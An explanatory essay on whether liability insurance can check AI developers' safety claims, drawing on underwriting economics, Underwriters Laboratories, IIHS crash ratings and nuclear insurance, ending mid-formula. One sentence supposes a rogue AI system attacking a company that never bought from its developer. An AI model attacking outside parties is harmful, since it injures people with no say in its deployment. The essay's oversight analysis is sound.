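# Insurance as a check on AI safety claims: what changes when the assessor pays for its errors

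## How an insurer's money comes to depend on accurate risk data

In liability insurance, an insurer promises to pay the damages that a client company owes to people it has harmed, in return for a yearly price called the premium. The insurer pays claims out of its own capital, so it loses money when it mistakes a dangerous client for a safe one. Some legal scholars now propose using this risk of loss as a check on the safety claims of artificial intelligence (AI) companies.

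The companies that make AI safety claims also hold most of the evidence about them. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, runs many of the tests on its own systems, and its staff see the near misses, failed safeguards and usage logs. The developer benefits from giving customers, investors and legislators a reassuring account of this evidence. Public agencies can't easily correct that account because they understand the systems less well than the developer does. An outside certifier could help, but one that the developer chooses and pays also benefits from being lenient. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes that the state require liability insurance instead.

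### A policy from application to claim

An insurer begins with underwriting, which means assessing a risk and deciding whether to cover it, at what price and on what terms. The applicant fills out a form about its operations and past losses. Applicants know that looking safe lowers the price. *Information, Risk, and Insurance*, a chapter in an open economics textbook, gives the example of car owners who want to persuade an insurer that they drive carefully.

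Insurers therefore check some of the answers. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a condensed article by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, mentions health screening for life insurance and site surveys for environmental cover. For an AI developer, Weil lists what an insurer could observe before any loss: the computing power that went into training, the results of capability and safety evaluations, and the scale of deployment. Some of this evidence is cheap to produce. Testers can attack a running AI system to find its failures, a practice known as red-teaming, at a cost far below anything comparable for a nuclear plant, as Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the market for AI cover, and so has an interest in the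 question.)

The insurer then sets the price by multiplying the chance of a loss by the amount it would have to pay, and adding a margin for expenses, profit and the possibility that the estimate is wrong. The policy sets a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay, and usually a deductible, which is the first part of any loss that the client must cover. Exclusions specify kinds of loss that the policy doesn't cover. Conditions require the client to take certain steps, such as keeping a particular safeguard running.

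Once a client has paid the premium, the insurer keeps more of it if the client has fewer losses, so it has a reason to keep monitoring the client. Car insurers do this with devices that record how people drive. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports a US study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman in which safer drivers tended to volunteer for monitoring in exchange for a possible discount, and then became 30% safer.

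After a claim, the insurer's adjusters investigate what happened. Under a liability policy, the insurer generally also pays for and manages the client's legal defence. It can then use what it learns to set the next premium. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven activities through which liability insurers influence conduct. Two of them, research and dealings with public regulators, reach well beyond the individual client.

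### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose a developer wants $100 million of cover. The insurer believes there is a 1% chance each year of a loss of at least that amount, so it expects to pay an average of $1 million a year in claims, and it charges $1.2 million. If the true chance is 3%, claims average $3 million a year and the insurer loses an average of $1.8 million a year. A certifier that charged, say, $300,000 to examine the same developer and made the same mistake would still keep its fee.

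| | Yearly income | Average result if the chance is 1% | Average result if the chance is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifier | $300,000 fee | +$300,000 | +$300,000 |
| Insurer | $1.2 million premium | +$200,000 | −$1.8 million |

The figures are invented, but the price is ordinary. Trout gives typical premiums of 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit for cyber policies, and 0.3% to 3% for "tech E&O", the errors-and-omissions cover that technology firms buy in case their products or services fail a client.

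A certifier that issues a bad certificate can lose its reputation, or its licence if the state issues one. But it faces that penalty only if someone traces an accident back to the certificate, and in the meantime a strict certifier loses clients to a lenient one. Weil expects the pressure from clients to outweigh the threat of that penalty. Ben-Shahar and Logue make a similar point about government in the Cato Institute article. They argue that an agency can do its main job with inaccurate information because it does not pay for the harm, whereas an insurer with inaccurate premiums loses profit and eventually goes out of business.

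In the same example, if the insurer suspects that one applicant in five is really a 3% risk, a test that identifies those applicants so the insurer can turn them away is worth up to $360,000 per applicant tested (a fifth of $1.8 million). That gives the insurer a budget for safety testing that the certifier, who earns a fixed fee, does not have.

The loss may take years to appear, though. If the true chance of a claim is 3% a year, the insurer has a 74% chance of going ten years without one. It would have collected $12 million and learned very little about the risk. An insurer with a hundred such clients would average three claims a year instead of the one it had planned for, and would notice fairly soon. There are only a few frontier developers, so nobody can price their largest risks by counting past losses. Insurers have to model the causes of loss instead, as they do for hurricanes and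 terrorism, and a model can be wrong for a long time before a claim reveals the error.

That delay also gives the underwriter who sets the price different interests from the insurer. Parsons, in *Moral Hazard in Liability Insurance*, lists "underwriting hazard" among the problems of this kind of cover. Trout, citing Parsons, describes the suspicion that underwriters underprice risks whose claims surface years later, because they get credit for the business now and leave the claims to their successors.

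### How a policy limit weakens the signal

In the example above, the loss equaled the policy limit, but in the worst accidents the loss is far larger. If a policy has a limit of $50 million and the developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of harm, the insurer's expected cost is 0.1% of $50 million, or $50,000 a year. The expected harm is 0.1% of $10 billion, or $10 million a year. If the developer grows careless and the chance doubles, the expected harm rises by $10 million a year, but the fair premium rises by only $50,000. A safeguard that brought the chance back down for $1 million a year would save the public far more than it cost, but a premium discount would cover only a small fraction of that cost.

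The developer is still liable for everything above the limit, but it can only pay what it has. If it has $2 billion, then of the $10 million in yearly expected harm, the insurer bears $50,000, the developer $2 million, and the victims the remaining $7.95 million. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay the full damages it owes, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Weil concedes that this problem applies to his own proposal. On extreme and very unlikely risks, an insurer has no more at stake than an auditor working for a fee.

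A higher limit would improve the signal, but the client has little reason to buy one. Insurance above $2 billion would protect the victims, but the developer would be paying premiums to cover damages it would never have paid itself. This is the standard argument for making cover compulsory, and evidence supports it. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found judgment-proof firms taking less care. One of them, Judson Boomhower's 2019 work on drilling companies, also found that an insurance requirement can improve matters. In theory, however, a firm close to bankruptcy may spend freely on precautions, since the money would otherwise go to the people suing it. Trout notes, following the economist Steven Shavell, that this effect fades as the accident becomes less likely, so it offers little reassurance about catastrophes.

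Everything so far assumes that the insurer can pay. An insurer's owners have limited liability too, and they can gain from risky investments while policyholders bear part of the losses, as an encyclopedia entry hosted by FindLaw explains. This is one economic reason governments supervise insurers' solvency. An insurer without enough capital to meet its claims is in much the same position as the certifier, because it collects a premium, which is larger than the certifier's fee, but doesn't pay in full for its errors.

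### False answers on the application

An insurer cannot check everything an applicant writes, but the law requires applicants to answer truthfully. If a client misstated something material, and the insurer relied on the misstatement when it issued or priced the policy, the insurer can rescind the policy (cancel it from the start) and refuse the claim. This lets the insurer take most applications at face value and investigate closely only the few clients that file a claim. In the Cato Institute article, Ben-Shahar and Logue call this "ex post underwriting" and argue that it keeps applicants honest for much less than it would cost to audit each one fully. An insurer has gone to court claiming that a client misstated facts about its cyber security.

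Whether a developer gains by understating its risk depends on how often the insurer detects the lie. Suppose a developer seeking the same $100 million policy knows its true annual risk is 3% but claims 1%. With the same 20% margin, its premium is $1.2 million instead of $3.6 million, so the lie saves $2.4 million a year. But the developer has a 3% chance of needing the $100 million payout. If the insurer always detects the lie and refuses to pay, the developer's expected loss is $3 million a year, $600,000 more than it saves. The lie becomes profitable on average if the insurer detects fewer than four in five.

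Rescission has two further weaknesses that matter for AI. It punishes a client that can pay its own debts, but a judgment-proof client may lose nothing it would have kept, while the people it harmed go without the insurance money. The rule also covers only false answers, so it depends on the insurer asking the right questions. A developer that has never tested for a dangerous ability can truthfully report that it knows of none. Insurers can abuse the rule as well, by asking deliberately vague questions and finding fault with the answers after a loss. Ben-Shahar and Logue acknowledge this abuse and would leave courts to penalise it.

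### Moral hazard, adverse selection and the winner's curse

Insurance can also reduce safety, because clients have less reason to prevent accidents when somebody else pays for them. Economists call this moral hazard. Deductibles, conditions, monitoring and premiums that rise with carelessness all help to limit it, but none works fully when the insurer cannot see how careful the client is. Trout considers the policy limit the main influence on the size of the problem. A high limit gives the insurer a strong interest in accurate data, but it also relieves the client of more of its own losses. He also expects moral hazard to be worse in liability cover than in cover for one's own losses, since people have reasons besides money not to get hurt themselves. The evidence for that is thin. In some American states injured drivers claim mainly on their own insurance, while in others they sue the driver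 at fault, and comparisons between the two groups have found no conclusive difference in accident rates.

Adverse selection arises when an insurer cannot tell high-risk clients from low-risk ones. As NAMIC, a trade association of American insurers, defines it, low-risk clients then buy less cover, and high-risk clients more, than they would at prices closer to their own expected losses. If half the applicants for the $100 million policy are 1% risks, half are 3% risks, and the insurer charges everyone $2.4 million, the safer applicants pay $2.4 million to cover an expected loss of $1 million, and some of them leave. If all of them leave, the remaining clients have expected losses of $3 million each, and the insurer has to raise its price. This risk gives the insurer a second reason to pay for testing. It also gives safer developers a reason to open their records, because a convincing test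 result lets them pay less than the average price.

Competition for a client also favors insurers that underestimate the risk. Suppose five insurers study one developer whose true risk is 3%, and estimate it at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. Their average is correct, but the insurer that estimated 1% quotes the lowest price, $1.2 million, wins the client and loses an average of $1.8 million a year. This is the winner's curse, best known from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. Experienced insurers protect themselves by charging extra when the evidence is unclear, and Trout interprets the industry's well-known dislike of ambiguity as this kind of protection. New entrants rushing to gain market share are less cautious.

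An insurer can also do well with prices that are wrong for nearly everyone. Suppose it covers a hundred of those clients, fifty at 1% and fifty at 3%, and they all stay, perhaps because the law requires cover. At $2.4 million each, the insurer collects $240 million and pays out $200 million on average. Its loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, is a comfortable 83%. Yet a client that spent $1 million a year to get from 3% down to 1% would receive no discount. Trout thinks cyber insurance shows how this can happen, because rough measures such as company size and sector can be enough to keep total losses under control. He still sees some benefit in such crude prices, because a premium that grows with the scale of deployment discourages reckless growth. But when prices are this crude, an insurer's profit is not evidence that anyone has measured a particular client's safety correctly.

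### Wanting the data, getting them and showing them

Supporters of insurance as a check on AI developers tend to combine three claims that each need separate evidence: that the insurer wants accurate data, that it can get the data, and that anyone else will see the data.

The arithmetic above supports the claim that insurers want accurate data, but only once they have committed to covering the risk. An insurer that finds a risk hard to assess can avoid the research by excluding the risk, offering a tiny limit, or setting a price that nobody will pay. Trout expects insurers to do this for catastrophic AI risks unless governments intervene, and he expects any premiums they do quote to exceed 10% of the limit. He writes that in new markets of any kind, insurers like to start with small policies and wait for losses to come in, and that some deliberately underprice to collect loss data faster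 than their rivals.

An insurer needs bargaining power as much as technique to get accurate risk data. The developer knows more than the insurer, and the technology changes fast enough to make last year's assessment out of date. The insurer can press for data mainly by refusing coverage, which works only on a client that needs the policy. A very large company can decline to answer and cover itself through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. The parent's own capital is then at risk, and there is no longer an independent assessor.

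An insurer has a financial reason to collect accurate risk data but not to publish it, because it profits from knowing things about a client that its competitors don't. Weil therefore wants the law to make insurers disclose their risk assessments and to hold them liable for false ones. He points out that insurers already file their rates and policy forms with state regulators, but regulators learn much less from a filed rate than they would from a finding about one developer's safeguards. Without some duty to disclose, an insurer could have accurate data while the public kept relying on the developer's account.

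### Harms for which nobody is liable

A liability insurer pays what its client legally owes, which may be much less than the harm the client does. Write p for the yearly chance of a harmful event, q for the chance that the event leads to damages the client must pay, D for the size of those damages and M for the policy limit. The insurer's expected cost is then

p × q × min(D, M),

where min(D, M) means whichever of the two is smaller. If q is zero, the whole product is zero, however likely or terrible the event. A developer might cause a harm so diffuse that no court could connect it to one company, or a harm that the law does not recognise as a wrong. A liability insurer would have no financial reason to ask about either.

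Under this formula, an insurer can also cut its costs in several ways, only some of which make anyone safer. It can insist on better safeguards, which reduce p or limit the damage when something goes wrong. It can reduce M. Or it can use good lawyers to reduce q, which Trout considers the worst way regulation by insurance can fail. A client that destroys the records of its own negligence, for example, lowers its liability without preventing any accidents. Something similar happens in cyber insurance, where insurers have sometimes provided lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, in case a plaintiff obtains them later. As a result, the client learns less from the breach.

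How far this goes depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a victim has to show that the company took less care than it should have, and courts often judge this by comparing the company with the rest of its industry. That leaves much to dispute in court. It can also give a dominant insurer a reason to oppose higher industry standards, since they would expose its other clients to more claims. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, so preventing harm becomes a more attractive investment than legal defence. Trout favours strict liability for this reason, and wants transparency laws alongside it.

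This mechanism also mostly doesn't apply to deliberate wrongdoing, because a criminal cannot insure against the consequences of his own attack. The developer whose model he used might be liable for poor safeguards, and its insurer would then care about them, but that again depends on what the law makes the developer pay for.

### The dispute over "regulation by insurance"

Legal scholars have argued for years about whether insurers act as regulators. *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by Ben-Shahar and Logue, makes the best-known case that they do. Insurers set standards, inspect, and investigate accidents, as agencies and courts do, and Ben-Shahar and Logue argued that insurers sometimes do this better because they have better information and face competition. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, lower the premium by more than the precaution costs, and take clients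 from its rivals. Their examples include workers' compensation, the cover American employers carry for injuries at work, where insurers adjust each employer's premium to its accident record. They reported some direct evidence that this has improved safety, especially in larger firms. They did not claim that regulation by insurers works everywhere, and they accepted that an insurer's incentives sometimes differ from society's.

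Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). As Trout presents it, the sceptics' central objection is that insurance creates moral hazard, so an insurer's inspections and conditions only patch a problem of its own making. Abraham and Schwarcz apply the same reasoning to deductibles, which are simply the part of the loss that the client has not insured. Against the argument from competition, they say that if one insurer pays to find out how a client can become safer, a rival can offer the now safer client a lower premium the following year without having spent anything. Insurers who foresee this will invest less. Trout grants much of this, but answers on deductibles that bearing even a small share of the cost can change people's behaviour a good deal, and cites the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, an American study of cost-sharing in medical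 care.

Much of the disagreement comes from what insurance is compared with. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare insurers with public agencies and courts. Abraham and Schwarcz ask whether less harm occurs than if the client had no insurance, which is a harder test and more relevant to a check on AI developers. Trout tries to settle when insurance can pass that test. If a company already had good reasons to take full care, insurance could only weaken them. Insurance can help where those reasons were weak, as with a judgment-proof company, or one that is racing competitors and harms outsiders rather than its own customers. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern fairly well. Insurance sometimes increased harm from small, frequent spills but appears to have reduced harm from rare, severe ones. Trout calls his survey of the empirical work behind his model cursory, so his account is plausible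 but has only limited support.

The most recent evidence comes from home insurance, and it favours the sceptics. Schwarcz (2026), in *Collective Coverage*, finds that premiums often fail to reflect even near-term climate risk, although insurers lose heavily from storms and fires. He cites California insurance department figures showing that in August 2023 only 14 of the state's 102 licensed home insurers gave discounts for protective work on an individual property. This is partly, he argues, because policies last one year while the risk builds over decades, many useful measures, such as controlled burns, need a whole community, and homeowners misread price signals. State control of premiums also distorts prices. Saad (2026), in *The Regulatory Paradox of Climate Insurance*, emphasises how public policy shapes insurers' incentives.

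Not all of this carries over to AI, which has a few large developers rather than millions of homeowners. An insurer can afford to send engineers to a client with a big policy, and people in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. The dependence on law does carry over, and so does the one-year term, since commercial liability policies also run from year to year. The two camps agree about specialised insurers. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that they can be quite effective at reducing losses, and nearly all the prominent successes Trout found involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders.

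## Electrical and crash-test laboratories founded by insurers

Fire insurers and car insurers in the United States each set up a laboratory to test other companies' products and publish the results. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), founded in Chicago in 1894, certifies electrical goods and many other products. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), founded in 1959, rates cars. Neither laboratory was set up to sell insurance, so when one missed a dangerous product, the insurers behind it paid the claims. People who want the state to license private verifiers for AI often cite UL, because manufacturers pay for its tests and the public still trusts its mark. Weil thinks UL's history supports compulsory insurance instead.

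### From electric light to building codes

Fire insurers had little experience of electric light when the organisers of the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago filled their buildings with it. The Chicago Underwriters' Association, a group of local insurers, employed William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring. *A Symbol of Safety* (Brearley, 1923) recounts that Merrill had already proposed a permanent testing laboratory to Boston's insurers, who turned him down. (UL held the copyright in the book, so its praise should be discounted somewhat.) In Chicago he got a room above a fire patrol station, about $350 worth of equipment, a helper and a clerk. Two regional insurers' organisations supported the work, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*.

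On 24 March 1894 Merrill tested an asbestos paper that its maker described as non-combustible and non-absorbent. The paper did not burn, but it soaked up water, which made it unsuitable for insulating wires. Wernick, in the company history *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, counts 75 tests in that first year and 1,000 in the first five. UL's engineers tried to reproduce the worst treatment a product might meet in use. They operated a batch of switches 6,000 times and dropped red-hot safes from third-storey height onto a pile of bricks.

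At first, separate groups of insurers did this work. When generators for acetylene, a gas used for lighting, began to explode, insurers' engineers in Chicago, Boston and Atlanta all studied them, and their reports conflicted. So the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers, concentrated the testing in Chicago. UL became a corporation in 1901.

A UL listing mattered to manufacturers partly because it reached the people who set insurance prices. *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* (Arnold, 1942), a tax decision that examined the laboratory's business in detail, found that insurers' local boards and inspection bureaus kept cabinets of UL's cards describing approved products. Many of UL's field representatives also worked for the bureaus that inspected and rated property for insurers. Brearley explains that insurers based premiums on schedules listing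 the separate hazards in a property, and would have been guessing at those prices without knowing how dangerous each hazard was. In the early 1920s, aircraft owners needed a UL certificate of airworthiness to get insurance.

UL's work also entered public rules. It contributed to early electrical codes and, after the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, helped the National Board develop building codes. In 1910, UL and several partners, including the federal Bureau of Standards, began studying how long building columns could stand in a fire. This work produced a standard curve of furnace temperature against time, which allowed engineers to give almost any type of construction a comparable fire rating. Federal, state or local authorities, not UL, approve products for use, and they often require a test by UL or another laboratory first.

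### Inspecting the factory as well as the sample

A manufacturer that expects a laboratory to test one sample can take special care over it, and even an honest manufacturer may let quality slip afterwards. UL therefore began inspecting factories in 1905 or 1906, and by 1914 its inspectors were working at about 1,000 of them. *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints the address to a fire-protection meeting in which Merrill gave that figure. He said that even the most careful test of a sample could not be a lasting guide to the product as a whole, and that 60% of UL's work now took place outside its own plant. In some industries, UL also collected and retested products that had been in use for a long time.

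Brearley describes a manufacturer who thought UL's inspections of his plants were unnecessary because his own specifications were stricter than UL's. UL's inspectors checked twelve of the plants and found that some used the wrong test methods and that none of his own inspectors was rejecting defective goods. He needed three years to fix all the problems.

UL also gave manufacturers demerits. If 5% of a roofing maker's samples failed one of the factory tests, the firm received 30 demerits for the period. The penalty rose more steeply above 6%, so a failure rate of 7% brought 48 demerits. A firm with too many demerits lost the right to use the label until UL had found and corrected the cause. UL sent each firm a table of its competitors' scores, with code letters in place of names.

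These inspections gave insurers a continuing check on goods that might end up in any building they covered. The public learned less, because UL published the names of products that passed but reported failures only to the manufacturer. A shopper who could not find a product on the list could not tell whether it had failed or its maker had never applied.

### Manufacturers' fees and insurers' control

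Manufacturers were paying for UL's tests well before insurers withdrew their support. UL's 1901 charter already allowed it to contract with manufacturers. In 1912 the National Board's president, George Babb, told its members that insurers had paid for UL's buildings and plant and received no rent or dividends. Manufacturers paid the operating costs of testing their own products, as nearly as UL could work them out. *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (Schulte, 2011) reprints the speech.

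The insurers originally invested about $300,000. Brearley attributes roughly $80 billion of fire cover in the early 1920s to the companies with shareholders. At that level, a fall in claims of less than $4 for every $1 million of cover would have repaid the investment in one year.

Wernick says insurers stopped supporting UL directly 22 years after its founding, or about 1916, when manufacturers' fees had made it self-sufficient. The date may be slightly wrong, because she says UL's London office opened the same year, but Merrill had described that office as already open in May 1914.

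Insurers kept control of UL after they stopped funding it. In the late 1930s UL claimed exemption from federal income tax as a charitable, educational or scientific organisation, or else as a business league, and the dispute put its accounts on record. Arnold found that in 1937 UL received about $1.74 million from manufacturers, after refunds, and only about $15,000 from investments, so fees supplied 99% of its income. Yet 13 of its 15 trustees were officers of fire insurance companies, and the other two were UL's own president and the National Board's general manager. The National Board had 198 votes at members' meetings, one for each of its member insurers, and the 16 other voting members had one each, so the Board held about 93% of the votes.

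UL lost the case and then the appeal. In the appeal judgment, *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner*, Minton (1943) described UL's work as "science for the sake of business" and held that any benefit to the public was incidental. He also noted that the trustees could charge insurers dues but had never needed to.

For at least twenty years, manufacturers paid for the tests, while the insurers who would lose money from a bad test chose the people in charge of UL. Manufacturers owed the testing fee whether their products passed or failed, which reduced UL's temptation to be lenient. Some temptation remained because UL also sold labels and factory inspections, which only approved products needed, so each extra approval could bring in more income. If UL had passed a dangerous product to earn that income, insurers across the country could have faced the claims.

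The limited evidence suggests that UL remained strict under this arrangement. Electric irons became popular after 1912, but early models often started fires, and Wernick reports that UL did not list one until 1926, about ten years after insurers had stopped contributing. Before listing any product, the engineers also had to convince a council of outside experts from governments and insurance organisations, which excluded anyone with a personal interest in the decision. Brearley adds that a grateful manufacturer once gave four engineers a thousand-dollar watch each. They handed the watches to UL's president, who made the manufacturer take them back. All of this comes from accounts that are friendly to UL or rely partly on its own publications. None of them measures how many fires the listings prevented, and Brearley's claim that UL saved thousands of lives a year is the laboratory's own estimate.

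### Who wanted an honest test

During the decades in which UL built much of its reputation, insurers no longer funded it, but they still elected its trustees and paid for fire losses. For that period, the tax case weakens the argument, made by defenders of manufacturer-paid certification, that UL proves a laboratory can stay reliable without insurers' money. If a developer hired its own verifier, the verifier's owners would lose nothing directly when it was wrong. UL's more recent record supports the defenders better. By the late 1990s, Wernick could describe UL as an independent non-profit supported by its clients' fees, with its marks appearing on more than 14 billion new products in a single year.

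Weil accepts that UL still works now that manufacturers pay for its tests. He reasons that people who buy a toaster are usually the people it would burn, so they want a safe one, and manufacturers pay for serious tests to satisfy them. But much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people other than the buyers. A company attacked by a rogue AI system may never have bought anything from the system's developer, so it can't reward the developer for stricter tests.

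Brearley offers a small piece of evidence that buyers valued a UL listing. At a Brooklyn auction in 1922, electrical dealers bid $10 a hundred for a case of receptacles after the auctioneer assured them that the goods were approved. When the buyer discovered that UL had not listed them, the auctioneer put the case up again, and the best offer was $4, a drop of 60%. But the dealers had to think about resale, and they might have wanted the label because customers feared fire, because their customers' insurers looked for it, or because a local inspector would reject unlisted goods. The auction supports Weil's view that the market rewarded a listing, but it doesn't show how much of that reward came from private caution and how much from pressure by insurers and officials.

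Electrical fires also injure people who did not buy the faulty product. Trout points out that a fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, so its owner has too little reason to pay for all the protection that would be worthwhile. An insurer that covers most of the street gains from protecting every house on it. Buyers of electrical goods probably bear more of their own risk than buyers of AI services do, but the difference is one of degree. UL may have needed insurers and building codes for the same reason that Weil thinks AI verification needs insurers.

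Unlike the insurers in Weil's proposal, however, the fire insurers covered the buildings that might burn. If a faulty socket set fire to an insured shop, the shop's insurer had to pay whether or not anyone could prove the socket's maker liable. A liability insurer covering the socket's maker would have had less reason to want accurate tests, since it could also have saved money by contesting liability in court. The closest AI equivalent of the fire insurers would be companies that insure the potential victims of AI systems, such as hospitals and banks that buy cover against cyberattacks.

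The insurers' unity also helped UL. In 1911, makers of fire hose could not easily shop for a more lenient laboratory, because the National Board's members all relied on UL. One manufacturer, the Gutta Percha and Rubber Manufacturing Company, sued the National Board that December, claiming that the Board had damaged its business and was an illegal monopoly. Makers of rubber-covered wire bargained instead, and Babb reported that they and UL had needed five years of discussion to agree on a standard.

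### Why rival car insurers pay for published ratings

Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They founded it nearly a decade before the federal government acted on car safety, according to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. (Dattani and Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works.) The institute developed crashworthiness ratings, which measure how well a car protects people in a crash, and lobbied for airbags. Trout and his co-authors write that this contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. The institute's share of that fall must be much smaller than the figure suggests, because insurers founded it more than halfway through the century, and roads, medicine and traffic law also changed.

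Because insurers pay for the ratings, a carmaker cannot threaten to take its fees to a more lenient laboratory. Weil emphasises that IIHS also rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. These ratings are a closer parallel to AI than tests of household appliances are, because they concern the safety of people other than the buyer. A buyer might pay little for that protection, but the driver's liability insurer has a reason to value it, since the insurer may have to pay damages, up to the policy limit, when the driver hits someone.

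Weil goes further and writes that the ratings stay honest because insurers have money at stake and demand accuracy. That is a reasonable inference from their incentives, but a test free of any conflict of interest can still be inaccurate if it resembles too few real crashes. Carmakers can also learn what a published test measures and strengthen only that part of the car. UL's factory visits would not catch this, because every car leaving the factory might match the tested one. The institute would have to vary the test or compare its ratings with injuries and deaths on the road.

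Each insurer profits from knowing things about its clients that its rivals don't, but insurers still have a reason to publish crash-test results. If an insurer discovers that a driver brakes late, it can raise that driver's premium or turn the driver away, and it loses this advantage once competitors know. A weakness in a popular car, however, affects the clients of every insurer. One insurer could use the knowledge privately to adjust its prices, but to get the car redesigned, it needs buyers and carmakers to see the result.

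Much of the saving from a safer car also goes to other insurers. When a driver causes a crash that injures someone in a safer car, the medical costs are lower, and under ordinary fault rules the at-fault driver's insurer pays less. An insurer that persuaded its own clients to buy safer cars would therefore share the benefit with its competitors.

Insurers have a financial reason to share the cost of testing. Suppose a testing programme costs $20 million a year and leads to changes in cars that reduce claims by $100 million across the industry. An insurer with a tenth of the market saves $10 million, so it would lose $10 million by funding the programme alone. If all insurers contribute according to their market share, that insurer pays $2 million and gains $8 million overall.

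Each insurer could still do better by leaving the others to pay. If this insurer withdrew and the programme shrank by a tenth, it would keep its $2 million contribution and lose only about $1 million in savings. An industry association can limit this free-riding by collecting from all its members. UL's rules provided for such a charge, with the National Board paying one share for each member company, but manufacturers' fees made it unnecessary.

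Joint funding also partly answers Abraham and Schwarcz's objection that a rival can profit from an insurer's safety research without sharing the cost, because a rival that funds the research jointly has already paid. The savings may not last, since competition tends to lower premiums once claims have fallen. Trout gives several reasons why insurers invest in safety anyway. One of them, the wish to undercut competitors, cannot explain a rating that all insurers fund and can read. His point about capital fits better, since an insurer has to hold money in reserve for bad years and can cover more clients with the same capital if its losses become smaller and steadier.

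## Nuclear insurers' estimates of reactor accidents

Nuclear power offers a rough comparison between an insurer's estimate of a danger and an estimate by someone with no capital at stake. The history of fire and car insurance offers none, though those insurers paid for safety tests. In 1975 a study commissioned by the US government put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Six years later, consultants inferred a chance of about 1 in 400 for a serious accident from the premiums nuclear insurers were charging. Trout takes this as evidence that the insurers judged the risk more accurately. But in March 1979, between the two estimates, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered severe core damage, so the insurers setting the later prices had evidence that the government's experts had lacked.

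### The layers of cover under the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, but the sums were too large for any one insurer to cover. Insurers therefore formed pools, in which many companies each take a share of every policy. A.D. Little's *SPS Effects On Electric Industry* (1977) gives the limits of the two original liability pools as $46.5 million and $13.5 million per accident, a total of $60 million.

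Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957 to guarantee money for victims and remove an obstacle to private investment, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for Congress. The Act made operators carry insurance and channelled the cost of claims to them, so victims would not have to work out whether the operator, the builder or a parts supplier should pay. The government promised to cover losses above the private insurance, up to a total of $560 million per accident, according to a 1970s study by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. The industry owed victims nothing beyond that total.

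For large reactors, Congress later replaced the government's promise with a charge on the whole industry. If an accident costs more than the private insurance covers, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute, up to a fixed amount per reactor. Private insurers now provide $500 million of liability cover for each site, and the total available exceeds $16 billion, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Private insurers therefore carry about 3% of the total, and the industry charge would supply the rest, over $160 million for each of the country's roughly 95 reactors. Trout adds that the insurers' maximum cover has not grown substantially since 1957, after inflation.

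The economist Anthony Heyes argues that the Act has largely removed individual operators' liability for off-site damage. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) goes further, claiming that because the Act pools risks under a cap, no operator has a reason to consider the cost of hazards specific to its own plant. This claim is roughly true of the industry charge, which is the same for well-run and badly run plants, though the charge does give every operator a reason to worry about other operators' reactors. The claim is less true of the private insurance, which costs more at some sites than at others.

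### Inspecting and pricing each site

The present liability pool, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), has no competitor for this cover. Its engineers follow a plant from design through operation, recommend ways to prevent losses and help investigate claims. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* lists gathering information for pricing as one purpose of its site inspections. The NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry runs to review its own plants, also carry out inspections.

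ANI uses its inspections to calculate an Engineering Rating Factor for each site, which can add a surcharge to the base premium. Trout, drawing on research by John Gudgel, reports that this factor correlates with the NRC's findings and with INPO's safety index, which INPO usually keeps confidential. So ANI's engineers seem able to tell better plants from worse ones, at least as other inspectors judge them. But they can read the NRC's reports before they visit, so they may not be seeing anything the NRC misses. Accidents have also been too rare to test whether any of the three measures predicts them.

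A surcharge has to be large enough for an operator to notice. *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981) reports that $160 million of liability cover for a site with one reactor cost between $273,000 and $750,000 that year, with an average of $380,000. Much of the variation came from the size of the reactor and the people and property nearby, which an operator cannot change by running the plant more carefully.

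An idle reactor cost its operator far more than liability insurance did. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by the utilities, paid up to $2 million a week for replacement electricity after a long accidental outage, and Chernick and colleagues thought this was well below the real cost in most of the country. At that rate, the average annual liability premium equalled about a day and a third of lost output, so a surcharge that doubled the premium would have cost the operator less than a two-day shutdown.

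### Working back from premiums to an accident rate

The NRC hired Chernick and colleagues to design a fund that would pay for dismantling reactors, not to test whether insurers were good forecasters. To design it, they needed to estimate the chance of an accident bad enough to close a plant permanently. They used the operating record, the government's 1975 study and existing insurers' premiums.

They assumed that an insurer sets its premium to cover expected losses and expenses, so the chance of a large loss can be recovered from the price:

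P = R × F × (1 − N) ÷ (S × A).

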